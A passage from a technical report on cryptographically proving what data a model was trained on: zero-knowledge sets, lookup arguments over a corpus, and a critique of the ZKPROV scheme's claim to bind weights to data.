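In 2003 Micali, Rabin and Kilian published a scheme that avoids both the sorting and the leak. In their zero-knowledge sets, every possible item has its own place in the tree. The bits of the item's hash give the path from the root, left for 0 and right for 1, and an item is absent if its place is empty. A tree of depth 128 has 2¹²⁸ places, too many to build, so the committer builds only the branches that lead to items in the set and stops at the first node of each empty branch. When someone asks about an absent item, the committer generates the missing part of that branch.

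To make this possible, the scheme uses two kinds of node. Every node holds a Pedersen commitment:

c = gᵐ · hʳ

Here m is the message, which for an inner node is a hash of the two nodes below it, and r is a random number. The values g and h belong to a mathematical group in which it is infeasible to work out exponents, and each node has its own h. On branches that lead to real items, the committing party does not know any x for which h = gˣ, and this leaves it unable to change m later. At the top of an empty branch it picks x first and sets h = gˣ. It can then switch to any other message m′ by using:

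r′ = r + (m − m′)/x

This works because m′ + x·r′ equals m + x·r, so the commitment c stays the same. The committing party can therefore attach a new empty branch to a node it fixed earlier. The two kinds of node look alike to the verifier.

A proof that an item is present must show that every node on its route is of the kind that cannot change. As a result, nobody can produce both a valid proof of presence and a valid proof of absence for the same item. This is useful for a filtered corpus. A trainer could place an excluded document behind a switchable node and prove it absent, but it could then never prove that the document is a member, so it could not load the document under a loader proof that used the same commitment.

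Sharma's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (2026), applies the scheme to a bank that suspects a company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records before training. The company publishes a commitment to each of its training records. For each training record, the bank gives an auditor a proof that the record is or is not among the bank's records, without revealing the bank's other records. A separate proof covers the gradient steps for linear and logistic regression.

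Sharma tested the matching on 4,096 training records from a public credit-card dataset, of which between 5% and 100% came from the bank's set. The auditor classified every record correctly. The test included no forged proofs, so it shows only that honestly generated proofs pass, and the protection against forged ones depends on the mathematics.

The same roles could work for filtered text, with the bank replaced by an organisation that keeps a list of hazardous documents and does not want to publish it. It would have to provide a proof for every document in the trainer's corpus. At 20 kilobytes each, the size that Sharma reports for a membership proof, the proofs for 1.83 billion documents would take up about 37 terabytes. The thesis gives inconsistent times, with 6.5 milliseconds for making and checking a proof of absence in one place and 11.5 milliseconds for checking alone in another.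 At those rates, 1.83 billion documents would take between four and a half and eight months on a single processor thread, or a few hours on a thousand.

If the trainer commits to the corpus instead, the organisation needs fewer proofs, only one proof of absence for each hazardous document on its list. But it then has to give the trainer the hashes of those documents, and a trainer who has copies of the documents can identify them from the hashes.

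In Sharma's protocol, the trainer commits to its data twice, column by column for the gradient proof and row by row for the matching, but nothing forces the two commitments to agree. A dishonest trainer could therefore train on one dataset and submit another for comparison. Sharma says the highest priority for future work is a proof that links the two commitments. A system with one tree for documents and another for packed examples has the same weakness if nothing links the trees.

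### Only exact copies match

Matching works only if two parties who hold the same record compute the same hash. Sharma therefore leaves out the random string that would hide each record, and acknowledges that an outsider could then test guesses about records with few possible values. Zero-knowledge neighbour proofs avoid this problem because they keep the plain hashes in the private witness.

Every version requires an exact match, so an absence proof does not detect a copy with one changed character. Records can also fail to match by accident. Sharma scales every feature to between −1 and 1 before committing to a record, so a trainer who used a different minimum and maximum would get a different key for the same customer.

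Some of this is easy to fix. Both sides can convert text to lowercase and remove punctuation and extra spaces before hashing. They can also hash every run of, say, 50 tokens instead of whole documents, which catches long passages copied into another text. However, a new run starts at almost every token, so a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need nearly 15 trillion entries. A paraphrase or translation would still go undetected, and a model can learn how to make a toxin from either.

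## Lookup arguments over a whole corpus

A trainer can make one proof that covers every training example instead of checking a Merkle path for each. This proof, called a lookup argument, shows that every entry in one committed list, the record, appears in another, the table. The record's entries, w_1 to w_n, are the leaf hashes of all training examples in every recorded batch. The table's entries, t_1 to t_N, are the leaf hashes of all training examples in the retained corpus. For the corpus of 15 trillion tokens in the previous section, N is about 1.83 billion, and n is about the same after one epoch.

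The record may contain repeats, and the verifier needs only a commitment to it. Hafezi, Anthoine and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of lookup arguments, that such an argument is of little interest by itself but becomes useful when another proof concerns the same committed list. This is true of a loader proof, since any trainer can fill a record with hashes copied from the table.

### Turning membership into a sum of fractions

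LogUp, which Haböck (2023), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*, set out and proved sound, reduces membership to an equation between two sums. To derive it, first encode the record as a polynomial with one factor per entry:

W(x) = (x + w_1)(x + w_2) ⋯ (x + w_n)

A polynomial splits into factors of this kind in only one way. So every entry of the record is in the table exactly when there are whole numbers m_1 to m_N for which:

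W(x) = (x + t_1)^m_1 · (x + t_2)^m_2 ⋯ (x + t_N)^m_N

The multiplicity m_j is the number of times, possibly zero, that the table entry t_j occurs in the record.

Powers are awkward to prove. Starknet, which documents LogUp for its own prover, notes that they raise the degree of the polynomial in step with the multiplicities. Haböck removes them with the logarithmic derivative, which is f′(x)/f(x) for a polynomial f. By the product rule, the logarithmic derivative of a product is the sum of the logarithmic derivatives of its factors. A factor x + a has the derivative 1, so it contributes 1/(x + a), and m copies of it contribute m/(x + a). Applying this to both sides gives:

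**Σ_i 1/(x + w_i) = Σ_j m_j/(x + t_j)**

Take the table {3, 5, 8, 9} and the batch (5, 5, 9). The multiplicities are 0, 2, 0 and 1, and the two sides are:

1/(x + 5) + 1/(x + 5) + 1/(x + 9) = 0/(x + 3) + 2/(x + 5) + 0/(x + 8) + 1/(x + 9)

They agree for every x that avoids a division by zero. At x = 1, for example, both equal 2/6 + 1/10, or 13/30.

If the batch also contains an excluded 7, making it (5, 5, 9, 7), the left side gains the term 1/(x + 7), which grows without limit as x approaches −7. No term on the right does this, because 7 is not in the table, so no choice of multiplicities can make the two sides equal for every x.

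The two sides can still be equal at a single x. If the trainer knew in advance that the verifier would test x = 1, it could give the table entry 3 a multiplicity of ½. This would add ½ ÷ 4 = 1/8 to the right side, the same amount the 7 adds to the left. The fraction would not stand out, because proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime. If the prime is 101, ½ becomes 51, since 2 × 51 leaves a remainder of 1. The trick fails at x = 2, where the right side gains 1/10 and the left side gains 1/9.

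The trainer must therefore commit to the table, the record and the multiplicities before anyone draws x at random. Cheating is then almost certain to fail if the field, which is the set of remainders that the proof system works with, is large enough. Clearing the denominators turns a false identity into a polynomial equation of degree at most n + N − 1, which has at most that many solutions. With 1.83 billion entries on each side and a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, the chance that x is one of those solutions is below 2⁻²²².

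Papini and Haböck (2023), in *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR*, spare the verifier from adding up billions of fractions. The prover, here the trainer, adds them in pairs up a tree, using the rule a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/(bd). The verifier then starts from the total and works down. At each level, a short exchange called the sumcheck protocol replaces a claim about the whole level with a claim about one random point in the level below. At the bottom, the trainer opens its commitments at a random point. With 3.66 billion fractions, the tree has 32 levels and the exchanges take about 500 short rounds in total. Besides the table and the record, the trainer has to commit only to the list of multiplicities.

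### How much work the table causes

The provers in LogUp and Plookup, an earlier argument from 2020, both have to process the whole table even if the record is short. Plookup merges the record and the table into one sorted list, which is 3, 5, 5, 5, 8, 9, 9 in the example above. Each step in the list either repeats a value, such as 5 to 5, or moves between neighbours in the table, such as 5 to 8. A 7 in the record would create the steps 5 to 7 and 7 to 8, which the table does not contain. Plookup requires the trainer to commit to the whole sorted list, whereas LogUp requires only the multiplicities. Haböck estimates from operation counts that LogUp is about 1.5 times as fast as a comparable version of Plookup for one list of lookups, and about four times as fast when 20 lists share a table.

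Other designs avoid processing the table for every proof. Zapico, Buterin and colleagues (2022) introduced *Caulk*, the first lookup argument whose proving time grows more slowly than the table. They report that it outperforms Merkle proofs inside a SNARK by a factor of 100, even when those proofs use the Poseidon hash. However, the prover's work grows with the square of the number of lookups. That square is about a million for a batch of 1,024 examples, but more than 10¹⁸ for a whole epoch.

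*cq* (Eagen, Fiore and Gabizon, 2022), short for cached quotients, keeps LogUp's identity but prepares one piece of the proof in advance for every table entry. In a single batch nearly all the multiplicities are zero, so the prover combines only the pieces for the entries that the batch uses. After the preparation, the time for n lookups grows as n log n rather than n², whatever the size of the table.

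*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving that search results came from a committed index, uses cq. It proved a search of one million items in 0.80 seconds and a search of 100 million in 1.98 seconds. The second proof took longer because the larger index required a longer search. The proofs reveal nothing about the index beyond the search result, which is close to what a trainer with proprietary text would want. But the table for 15 trillion tokens would be 18 times larger than the 100-million-item index, and the paper does not report how long the preparation took.

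Hafezi and colleagues estimate that preparing a table with 2³² entries for cq would take around 2³⁷ group operations, the basic steps of elliptic-curve cryptography, and that this would take days on a high-performance server. A table of 1.83 billion entries would need about half as many operations. This is little work compared with a frontier training run, and a developer could spread it over many machines. A harder problem is that cq needs public parameters as large as the table. According to Setty, Thaler and Wahby (2024), in *Unlocking the Lookup Singularity with Lasso*, the largest parameters then available supported fewer than 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) entries. The trainer would also have to repeat the preparation whenever it changed the table, or keep a separate table for each collection it added during the run.

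Lasso, the argument that Setty and colleagues introduce, needs no such preparation and can handle tables of 2¹²⁸ entries if they have the right structure. For example, to show that a number is in a table of all the whole numbers below 2³², a prover can split the number into two 16-bit halves and look up each half in a table of 65,536 entries, so nobody has to write out the larger table.

Splitting a table into smaller ones does not work for hashes, because the hashes in a corpus follow no rule that smaller tables could capture. If a corpus had just two hashes, 35 and 58, and the trainer split them into digits, the first digits would be 3 and 5 and the second digits 5 and 8, so 38 and 55 would also pass. Lasso still works on a table without structure, but its prover has to commit to about n + N numbers, which again means processing the whole table. These numbers are small, and Setty and colleagues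 estimate that committing to small numbers takes about a tenth of the work of committing to full-sized ones.

Hafezi and colleagues find that when a table is much larger than the number of lookups, existing lookup arguments either rely on the table's structure or need preprocessing that becomes impractical as the table grows. One compromise they describe is to commit to the table with a Merkle tree and check the paths inside a general-purpose proof, as in the previous section.

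| Argument | Prover's work for n lookups | Preparation of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Plookup | (N + n) log(N + n) | Only a commitment |
| LogUp with the tree of fractions | N + n | Only a commitment |
| Caulk | n² + n log N | N log N |
| cq | n log n | N log N |
| Lasso, table without structure | N + n | Only a commitment |
| Lasso, structured table | Proportional to n, plus a small part for the sub-tables | None |

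The usual versions of all these arguments treat the table as public. This is acceptable if the trainer puts a secret random string in each leaf, because the hashes then don't reveal the leaves' contents. The verifier can compute both the Merkle root and the table commitment from the full list of leaf hashes and check that both commit to the same list. A trainer who wants to hide the hashes too can use cq++, a variant of cq that keeps the table private, but must then prove that the hidden table contains the leaves under the published root.

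Caulk is designed to hide the record and which positions in the table it uses. The basic protocols of cq and Lasso are not zero-knowledge, so the trainer would need an extended version of either to hide the record.

### What a benchmark of small tables can tell

In a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, *A Comparative Performance Analysis of Modern Zero-Knowledge Lookup Arguments*, Yu (2025) tested six lookup arguments in one software framework: Plookup, Caulk, Baloo (a successor to Caulk), cq, Lasso and LogUp with the tree of fractions. Lasso and LogUp had the shortest set-up times and produced proofs orders of magnitude faster than the older arguments. Their proving times hardly changed with table size. Their proofs grew slowly with the table, whereas Plookup's stayed the same size. Yu recommends LogUp for small tables and Lasso for large ones.

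These results come from small tables. One comparison fixes the table at 2,048 entries, and another result uses a table of 4,096. A table for 15 trillion tokens would be almost 900,000 times as large as the first. Proving times would not stay flat at that size, because the work in LogUp grows with N + n. Yu's advice to use Lasso for large tables depends on splitting them into smaller ones, which is not possible with a list of hashes.

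The benchmark resembles a full training run in its ratio of table entries to lookups. Yu's tables had between 2 and 16 entries per lookup, which is much closer to the ratio for a whole epoch than for a single batch. Caulk and cq are designed for tables much larger than the number of lookups, so the test showed little of their advantage. Their poor results are still relevant to a proof over a whole epoch.

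### One batch or a whole epoch

With batches of 1,024 examples and a table of 1.83 billion entries, a trainer that made a separate LogUp proof for every batch would process the whole table about 1.8 million times per epoch. The cq argument is meant for such small lookups into a large table. But the trainer can instead wait until the end of the epoch and make one proof for all the batches. The record is then as long as the table, so very little work is wasted by using an argument whose work grows with N + n.

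Counting the multiplications in the tree of fractions gives a rough estimate of the proving time. Adding two fractions takes three multiplications, so adding 3.66 billion of them takes about 11 billion. If each multiplication counted as one constraint, the trainer would need about 11 seconds at the billion constraints a second that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume. A real proof would take longer, because the multiplications involve larger numbers and the trainer also has to make the commitments and carry out the sumcheck. Even if it took a hundred times as long, it would take under 20 minutes, compared with 71 minutes for separate Merkle paths.

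If the verifier doesn't want to wait until the end of the epoch, the trainer could make 100 proofs at regular intervals, each covering 1% of the batches. It would process the table 100 times, which by the same rough count would take about nine minutes in total. For a few batches that the verifier picks at random, Merkle paths are good enough. The paths for a batch of 1,024 examples need about 2.4 million constraints, or a few milliseconds of proving. These two options leave little need for cq and its preparation. Hafezi and colleagues' finding about large tables is correct, but it matters much less for a training run than for a search engine, where every query needs its own proof.

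If the trainer must also spend 39 hours hashing private text inside the proof, removing the 71 minutes for the paths cuts the total by only 3%. Lookup arguments help most when the record contains only leaf hashes.

If the table has no duplicates, the multiplicity m_j is also the exact number of times the trainer used example j. Adding up the multiplicities for all the medical papers gives their share of the epoch, so the trainer can prove a quota by source without keeping a running count at every step.

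### When every example appears exactly once

If an epoch uses every training example once, the record is simply the table in a different order. Every multiplicity is 1, and there is no need to commit to any of them. The trainer only has to prove that the two lists are equal as multisets, which means that they contain the same entries the same number of times:

(x + w_1)(x + w_2) ⋯ (x + w_n) = (x + t_1)(x + t_2) ⋯ (x + t_N)

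Suppose the table is {3, 5, 8, 9} and the record is (8, 3, 9, 5). At x = 1 the left side is 9 · 4 · 10 · 6 = 2,160, which equals the right side. If the trainer replaces the 3 with an excluded 7, the left side becomes 4,320. If the trainer uses the 5 twice and leaves out the 3, it becomes 3,240. The check therefore catches values from outside the table, but it also catches repeats and omissions, which the membership claim allows.

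Real epochs rarely match the table exactly, since a loader may drop the examples that do not fill the last batch. The trainer can commit to a short list of these leftovers and prove that the record and the leftovers together equal the table. Avramov and colleagues describe how to combine lists this way by multiplying their products. Deliberate repetition, like that of Olmo 3's code documents, is harder to handle with this method, and LogUp's multiplicities suit it better.

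### Hashes in several pieces

Many fast proof systems use a 31-bit prime, such as 2³¹ − 1, because processors handle numbers of that size quickly. A full hash does not fit into one such number. If each hash consists of eight of them, the trainer must look up all eight together, which Hafezi and colleagues call a vector lookup.

Looking up the pieces of a hash separately would let the trainer use excluded documents. The table has 1.83 billion entries and each piece has only about 2.15 billion possible values, so a random piece has a 57% chance of matching the piece in the same position of some hash in the table. All eight pieces of an excluded document's hash would match about 1.2% of the time. The trainer could keep adding spaces to the document until a version passed, which would take about 85 attempts on average.

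A vector lookup prevents this by compressing each hash into one number. After the trainer has committed to both lists, the verifier picks a random α, and both sides replace each hash (d_1, …, d_8) with:

d_1 + α·d_2 + α²·d_3 + … + α⁷·d_8

Two different hashes almost never compress to the same number, so the trainer can apply LogUp to the compressed numbers. Both α and x must come from a larger field than the one with 2³¹ − 1 elements. A false identity between two lists of 1.83 billion entries could hold for up to 3.66 billion values of x, more than the small field has elements, so drawing x from that field would guarantee nothing. A standard remedy is to treat groups of four remainders as single numbers, which gives about 2¹²⁴ possibilities and reduces the chance of accepting a false identity to about 2⁻⁹².

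Vector lookups can also prove that a whole list of excluded documents is absent. Avramov and colleagues explain that an ordinary lookup cannot do this because it shows only that a match exists somewhere in the table, while proving absence means ruling out every entry. The trainer can instead build a table of neighbouring hash pairs, such as (45, 64), from the previous section's sorted list and look up one pair for each excluded document. Lasso is well suited to checking that the document's hash lies between the two values, because such comparisons use tables of consecutive whole numbers.

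### Fixing the order

An ordinary lookup ignores order. The record (9, 5) passes against the table {3, 5, 8, 9} just as (5, 9) does. If a public seed has fixed the batches, the verifier will want to check that each example is in the right place. An indexed lookup does this by adding each example's position to the table, which becomes (0, 3), (1, 5), (2, 8), (3, 9). If the seed selects positions 1 and 3, the trainer has to look up (1, 5) and (3, 9). A record with the two examples swapped would need (1, 9), which is not in the table. With a secret seed, the trainer commits to the list of positions and proves separately that the sampler produced it.

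Treating the position as one more piece of the hash adds very little work. Setty and colleagues instead pack the position and the value into a single number, but a full hash leaves no room for the position. In *Logup**, Soukhanov (2025) gives an indexed version of LogUp that requires less work, but he designed it for small tables.

Labels can also separate the stages of a run. Avramov and colleagues attach a step number to every entry, so that one argument can cover many steps while each entry matches only entries from the same step. A trainer who adds data halfway through a run could label each table entry with the stages that may use it. One proof would then cover the whole run while preventing early batches from using data committed later.

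### Multiplicities that wrap around

The check can also fail if the field is too small. In arithmetic modulo p, p copies of any number sum to zero. If p were 7, seven copies of an excluded document would contribute 7/(x + w) = 0 to the left side, and the check would not detect them. Haböck's proof of LogUp therefore requires p to be larger than the number of lookups.

Eagen and Haböck (2024), in *Bypassing the characteristic bound in logUp*, warn that large proofs may exceed this limit with the 31-bit primes in common use. The smallest prime they name, BabyBear, is about 2.01 billion. An epoch of 1.83 billion training examples is only 9% below it. Two epochs would exceed it, as would one epoch with examples half as long. Even one epoch of the original examples can be a problem because LogUp provers usually pad their lists to a power of two, and the next one is 2³¹, which is larger than every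 31-bit prime. The verifier must then ensure that the trainer fills the extra places with a fixed entry from the table.

To exploit the gap, a trainer would have to record the same excluded example at least two billion times, and no useful training run would contain that many copies. But the verifier sees only a commitment to the record and should not have to guess what is in it. The trainer can avoid the problem by proving each part of the run separately, with fewer than p lookups in each. For a single pass, it can use the product form of the multiset check, which has no such limit.

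Eagen and Haböck's fix keeps everything in one argument. After the trainer commits to the record, the verifier draws another random number β, and the i-th fraction on the left becomes βⁱ/(x + w_i). The multiplicity of a table entry is now the sum of βⁱ over the positions i where the record uses it. Copies of an excluded document have different weights, and the trainer cannot make them cancel because it chose the record before it knew β. The fix adds one multiplication to each addition of fractions and requires no further commitments.

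## What a proof of the data loader alone shows: the case of ZKPROV

Suppose a trainer has done everything so far without a flaw. It published the Merkle root of the retained corpus D before training, recorded a commitment c_t to the batch at every step t, and proved that every recorded training example is in D. The verifier then knows that this statement is true:

**for every step t from 0 to T − 1, c_t is a commitment to a batch B_t, and B_t ⊆ D.**

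A loader proof does not involve the model's weights, so a proof that is valid for one model is equally valid for any other, including one that was never trained on D. To learn anything about a particular model, the verifier needs further statements.

### The missing statements

Each row of the table gives one missing statement and a way an honest team could make it false. U is the declared update rule.

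| Missing statement | In symbols | How it could fail without bad intent |
|---|---|---|
| The processors used the recorded batch and no other data | θ_{t+1} = U(θ_t, B_t) for every t | The team skips unusually large updates, as Marin did |
| Training began from fresh weights | θ_0 = Init(s_0) for a declared seed s_0 | The team starts from the weights of an earlier experiment |
| The record includes every update | No update outside steps 0 to T − 1 | The team adds a last phase on new data and does not record it |
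| Nobody chose the order for its effect | The order follows from a seed that the trainer could not pick | The team restarts with another seed after a bad run |
| The released weights came from this run | θ_released = θ_T | The team publishes an average of the weights from several runs |

A claim that training excluded certain documents is not undermined if the processors did not use a batch that the loader delivered, but it can be undermined if they used an input that the record omits. That input could be another model's outputs, as in distillation, and that other model may have trained on excluded text. It could also be the initial weights, which can contain whatever an earlier run learned.

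The order of the batches is also a gap. It can change what the model learns from permitted documents, although it cannot bring in an excluded one. A trainer could train with several seeds, release the model it likes best, and still produce a valid proof of the complete training run. This matters to a verifier who wants assurance about the model's behaviour as well as its data.

Hardware records, replay and gradient proofs can establish some of these statements, but they add overhead. A scheme with less overhead that tied the weights to the data without proving each training step would be very useful.

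### What ZKPROV signs, commits to and proves

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) try to build such a scheme in *ZKPROV*. They promise statistical guarantees that a model "could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed training data". In their example, a doctor asks a language model about the life expectancy of a hospital's breast cancer patients and wants evidence that the answer comes from a model trained on the hospital's own records.

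The protocol, as they first described it in June 2025, has three parties. An authority, such as the hospital, owns the datasets, and the protocol assumes that it is honest. A provider trains the model and answers questions, and may cheat. A user asks the questions and checks the proofs. They proceed as follows:

1. The authority arranges a dataset in a hash tree and signs a short description m, which contains the tree's root, some topic labels and an identifier.
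2. The provider checks the signature, fine-tunes the base weights W_0 on the dataset to get new weights W, and computes the difference ΔW_j = W_j − W_0,j for each layer j of the model.
3. The provider commits to the signature, the description, the base weights and the differences, using a fresh random number for each commitment.
4. From the random numbers in the commitments to the signature and the description, the provider derives a challenge vector v_j for each layer. This is a list with one number for each weight. The provider then computes a "binding value" and commits to it:

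   B_j = Σ_k ΔW_j[k] · v_j[k]

5. When the user sends a prompt p, the provider returns an answer r and a hash of p, r and the commitment to the description.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the signature on m is valid, each B_j is the correct sum for a correctly derived v_j, each ΔW_j equals W_j − W_0,j, and the final hash is correct.

Suppose a layer has three weights, fine-tuning changes them by (2, −1, 4), and the challenge vector is (3, 5, 2). The binding value B_j is then 6 − 5 + 8 = 9. The entries of a real challenge vector come from a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements. If they are random and the provider cannot predict them, two different updates almost never give the same value, so B_j works as a fingerprint of the update.

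### Whether the proof depends on the training

Ritual's *vTune*, a separate method for checking fine-tuning, starts from the criterion that a scheme should reliably distinguish a model fine-tuned on the given dataset from one that was not. The same criterion suits ZKPROV. *vTune*'s examples of cheating include returning the model unchanged and adding random noise to the weights.

ZKPROV does not meet this criterion. If the model is unchanged, every difference is 0 and so is every binding value. The sums and the subtraction are still correct, and the authority's signature is still valid. If random noise changes the three weights by (7, 0, −3), the binding value is 21 + 0 − 6 = 15, which is also a correct sum. The user cannot tell whether 9, 0 or 15 is the right value, because nobody can work out the right value without doing the training.

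The dataset enters the proof only through the root in the signed description. Namazi and colleagues argue that only someone with a valid signature can compute the challenge vectors. However, their formula uses the random numbers, which the provider draws itself, and neither the signature nor the description. Adding the description to the formula would not solve the problem. The vector would then be specific to the dataset, but the binding value would still be a fingerprint of an arbitrary update.

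The subtraction relation does not help either. ZKPROV says it stops a provider from passing off arbitrary weight differences as fine-tuning, but any two sets of weights have a difference. There is no public commitment to W, so the relation does little more than define W as W_0 + ΔW. The protocol instructs the provider to fine-tune, but none of the four relations includes that step or requires the answer r to be the model's output for the prompt p.

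An accepted ZKPROV proof shows that the provider holds the authority's signature on a description of the dataset, has committed to some change in the weights, and has attached the description to a particular question and answer. The change in the weights could have come from any data, or been made without using data at all.

Namazi and colleagues want to show that the authorised dataset D influenced the model. Even that would be too weak for a filtered corpus, because D also influences a model trained on all of D and a thousand excluded documents. A developer that filters its data has to show that no other data influenced the model.

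### The security definition

The paper names three security properties: zero knowledge, soundness and "dataset exposure binding". The last is the one that matters here, because it means a valid proof implies that the authorised dataset influenced the model.

Cryptographers usually define such a property as a game and prove that no feasible attacker can win it. In ZKPROV's soundness game, a cheating provider may collect signatures on descriptions of its choice before it produces a proof. It wins if the user accepts the proof and the proof contains a signature on a description that the authority never signed. A provider that has a genuine signature but trained on other data does not win, so proving that no feasible attacker can win does not rule out this provider. The paper treats dataset exposure binding as part of soundness instead of giving it a separate game, but the soundness proof covers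 only four kinds of forgery, one for each relation, and none of them is training on the wrong data.

If the challenge vectors are unpredictable, the theorem does limit the probability that a wrong binding value passes by luck. That probability is at most the number of weights divided by the size of the field, or about 2⁻²²¹ for a model with 8 billion weights. By comparison, *ZKBoost*, which covers models built from decision trees, includes the training algorithm in its definition of soundness. Under that definition, a proof for an unchanged model would be a proof of a false statement.

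### What the measurements show

Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 800 biomedical questions and ran the proofs on a MacBook Air. They report the same six times in two different experiments:

| Proving time | Checking time | Described first as | Described later as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 843 ms | 428 ms | 8 layers | 1 dataset, 8 layers |
| 1,129 ms | 727 ms | 16 layers | 2 datasets, 8 layers each |
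| 1,450 ms | 1,055 ms | 32 layers | 3 datasets, 8 layers each |

Two datasets with 8 layers each make 16 layers, but three make 24, not 32. A comparison with other systems gives still other figures, 122 seconds to prove and 1.5 seconds to check. The paper also describes checking time as independent of the number of layers, yet it more than doubles between 8 and 32 layers.

The number of constraints is also hard to explain. Each dataset in the second experiment involves 800,000 weights, about 0.01% of the model, and its proof has about 10,000 constraints. Multiplying each of the 800,000 secret weights by its own secret number would normally take at least 800,000 constraints, so the timed program may have proved less than the protocol describes.

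Even a full implementation of ZKPROV would take far less computation than proving the training. Training takes about three multiply-and-add operations per weight for every token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 90 constraints per operation, which makes 270 constraints per weight per token. ZKPROV does not prove the training, so it needs only one multiplication per weight for the whole run, plus the hashing that generates the challenge vectors.

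The authority's signature is still useful. If an independent body checked a filtered corpus and signed its root, the verifier of a loader proof against that root would not have to assume, as *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* does, that the dataset is authentic. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with a separate proof of training, which would supply the missing relation.

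### The case for a loader proof alone

A loader proof relates the training batches to the data but leaves out the weights. ZKPROV includes the weights without relating them to the data, so neither proof shows where the weights came from. A loader proof can still be useful.

Its clearest use is against honest mistakes. Large corpora are split into many files, called shards, and a loader can easily open an old or unfiltered one. If the trainer hashes the tokens as the loader delivers them, the hashes from a wrong shard will not be in D and no valid proof will exist. (If the trainer builds the record from a list of file names instead, the mistake goes unnoticed.) Marin's stored copy of a dropped file was a mistake of this kind. A record of batch hashes would also have helped with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, since it would have shown which version of the Pile the loader read, without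 anyone rerunning the training. A developer can catch such mistakes privately with an ordinary hash check. The proof gives outsiders evidence that the check passed, provided they trust the developer to record honestly.

The record also limits what the trainer can claim later. Suppose a former employee leaks the weights from steps 80,000 and 81,000. With a fixed record, investigators who can obtain the batches can rerun those 1,000 steps from the first set of weights and check whether the result is close to the second. Without a fixed record, the trainer could look for batches that fit its account. The trainer would also have to explain why the model recites a long passage from a document proved absent from D. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a quotation in a permitted document, but anyone with access to D can search for it.

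A signed record also lets a regulator or a court establish who made a false statement. The statement that all T batches came from the corpus under a particular root is either true or false, whereas "we filter our training data" is so vague that a company could defend it after almost any discovery.

Finally, stronger schemes need the same parts. For example, Sharma and Akgül et al. both combine membership checks with proofs of the weight updates. A trainer can start recording now and add other evidence later. Adding the record after the run is much harder, because the trainer could have tailored it to fit.

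### The objection that it is only a declaration

Making a loader proof requires the corpus, some hashing and a modest amount of computing, but no training. A trainer could therefore produce a valid proof for a run that never took place. The objection is that a commitment with no tie to physical work is only a declaration. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that rules based on training compute already depend on self-reporting, because nobody has a technical means of verifying training, whereas international regulation of dangerous technologies has historically relied on technical verification. A loader proof on its own makes the self-report more detailed but does not verify that the training took place.

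How much this matters depends on what the verifier is worried about. Suppose, for illustration, that before seeing any proof the verifier puts the chance of a clean run at 90%, the chance that excluded documents got in by accident through the loader at 7%, and the chance that the trainer used them deliberately and will lie about it at 3%. If the record comes from what the loader delivered, the trainer can't produce a valid proof in the accidental case but can produce one equally easily in the other two. After seeing a valid proof, the verifier should therefore rule out an accident and put the chance of a clean run at 90/93, or about 97%, and the chance of deliberate use at 3/93, or about 3.2%, which is slightly higher than before.

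Declarations are useful in arms control when inspectors can check them. Under nuclear safeguards, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors then measure it and look for discrepancies. Likewise, a loader proof creates a record that investigators could contradict, but this will deter a trainer from fraud only if the trainer expects someone to obtain leaked weights, replay some training steps or examine the machines. Where no such check is likely, the proof is still good evidence against mistakes, but it is little better than a signed promise as evidence against fraud.

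Calling it a proof can also mislead buyers. One who hears that a developer has "cryptographically proved" its use of filtered data will probably believe more than was proved. Even specialists can easily make this mistake. ZKPROV's cryptography may be sound, but its headline claim does not follow from it.

### Proving a property and proving the training

Researchers trying to certify facts about training data met the same problem early on. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, consider a developer who must show, for instance, that women make up a required share of its training records. In their cryptographic method, the developer proves first that the dataset has the property and then that the model was trained on that dataset. Without the second proof, a dishonest developer could pass the check with one dataset and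 train on another.

In their design, the developer splits every number into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers, which must not collude. For example, 37 could become 82 and 55, which add up to 137, or 37 modulo 100. The servers compute on the shares, first to check the property and then to train the model. The check needed about 0.01 gigabytes of communication. Training networks of only three layers took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of communication. Training accounts for almost all of the overhead, just as the gradient proof does when a trainer adds one to a loader proof.

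Duddu and colleagues also tried to avoid that overhead by reading the property from the weights. They trained a classifier on the first layers of many models whose training data they knew. On census records, it worked perfectly when the required share of women was 0% or 100%. For requirements between 40% and 70%, it accepted only 12% to 15% of the models that should pass when set to accept no more than 5% of those that should fail. If the share of women in a dataset is this hard to read from the weights, a few excluded documents among billions will be much harder to detect.

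Other work combines proofs about the data with proofs of training. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* aims to prove that a dataset has certain properties, that the model was trained on it, and that the same model answered customers' queries. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, in which a provider commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask the provider to evaluate any function of the data and weights. If they chose a hazard classifier, its output would apply to the data that the model could be shown to have learned from.

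Secure hardware can supply the second part with less overhead. *Laminator* (2024) runs the training inside a protected area of an Intel processor, which hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the result. Large language models do not fit in such an area, and their loaders read records in random order from ordinary disks, where someone could alter them. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a protected virtual machine connected to an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The machine hashes each record as the program reads it and adds the hash to a running total that does not depend on the order. The overhead was under 11% for common operations.

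This nearly provides the missing statement that the processors used the recorded batch, but it relies on trust in Intel and NVIDIA instead of mathematics. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as tampering with the connections to memory or swapping GPUs. That exclusion is easier to accept when a developer rents its machines from an independent cloud company than when it owns the data centre.

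## Tying the committed data to the machines: the design of Peigné, Nguyen and Wang

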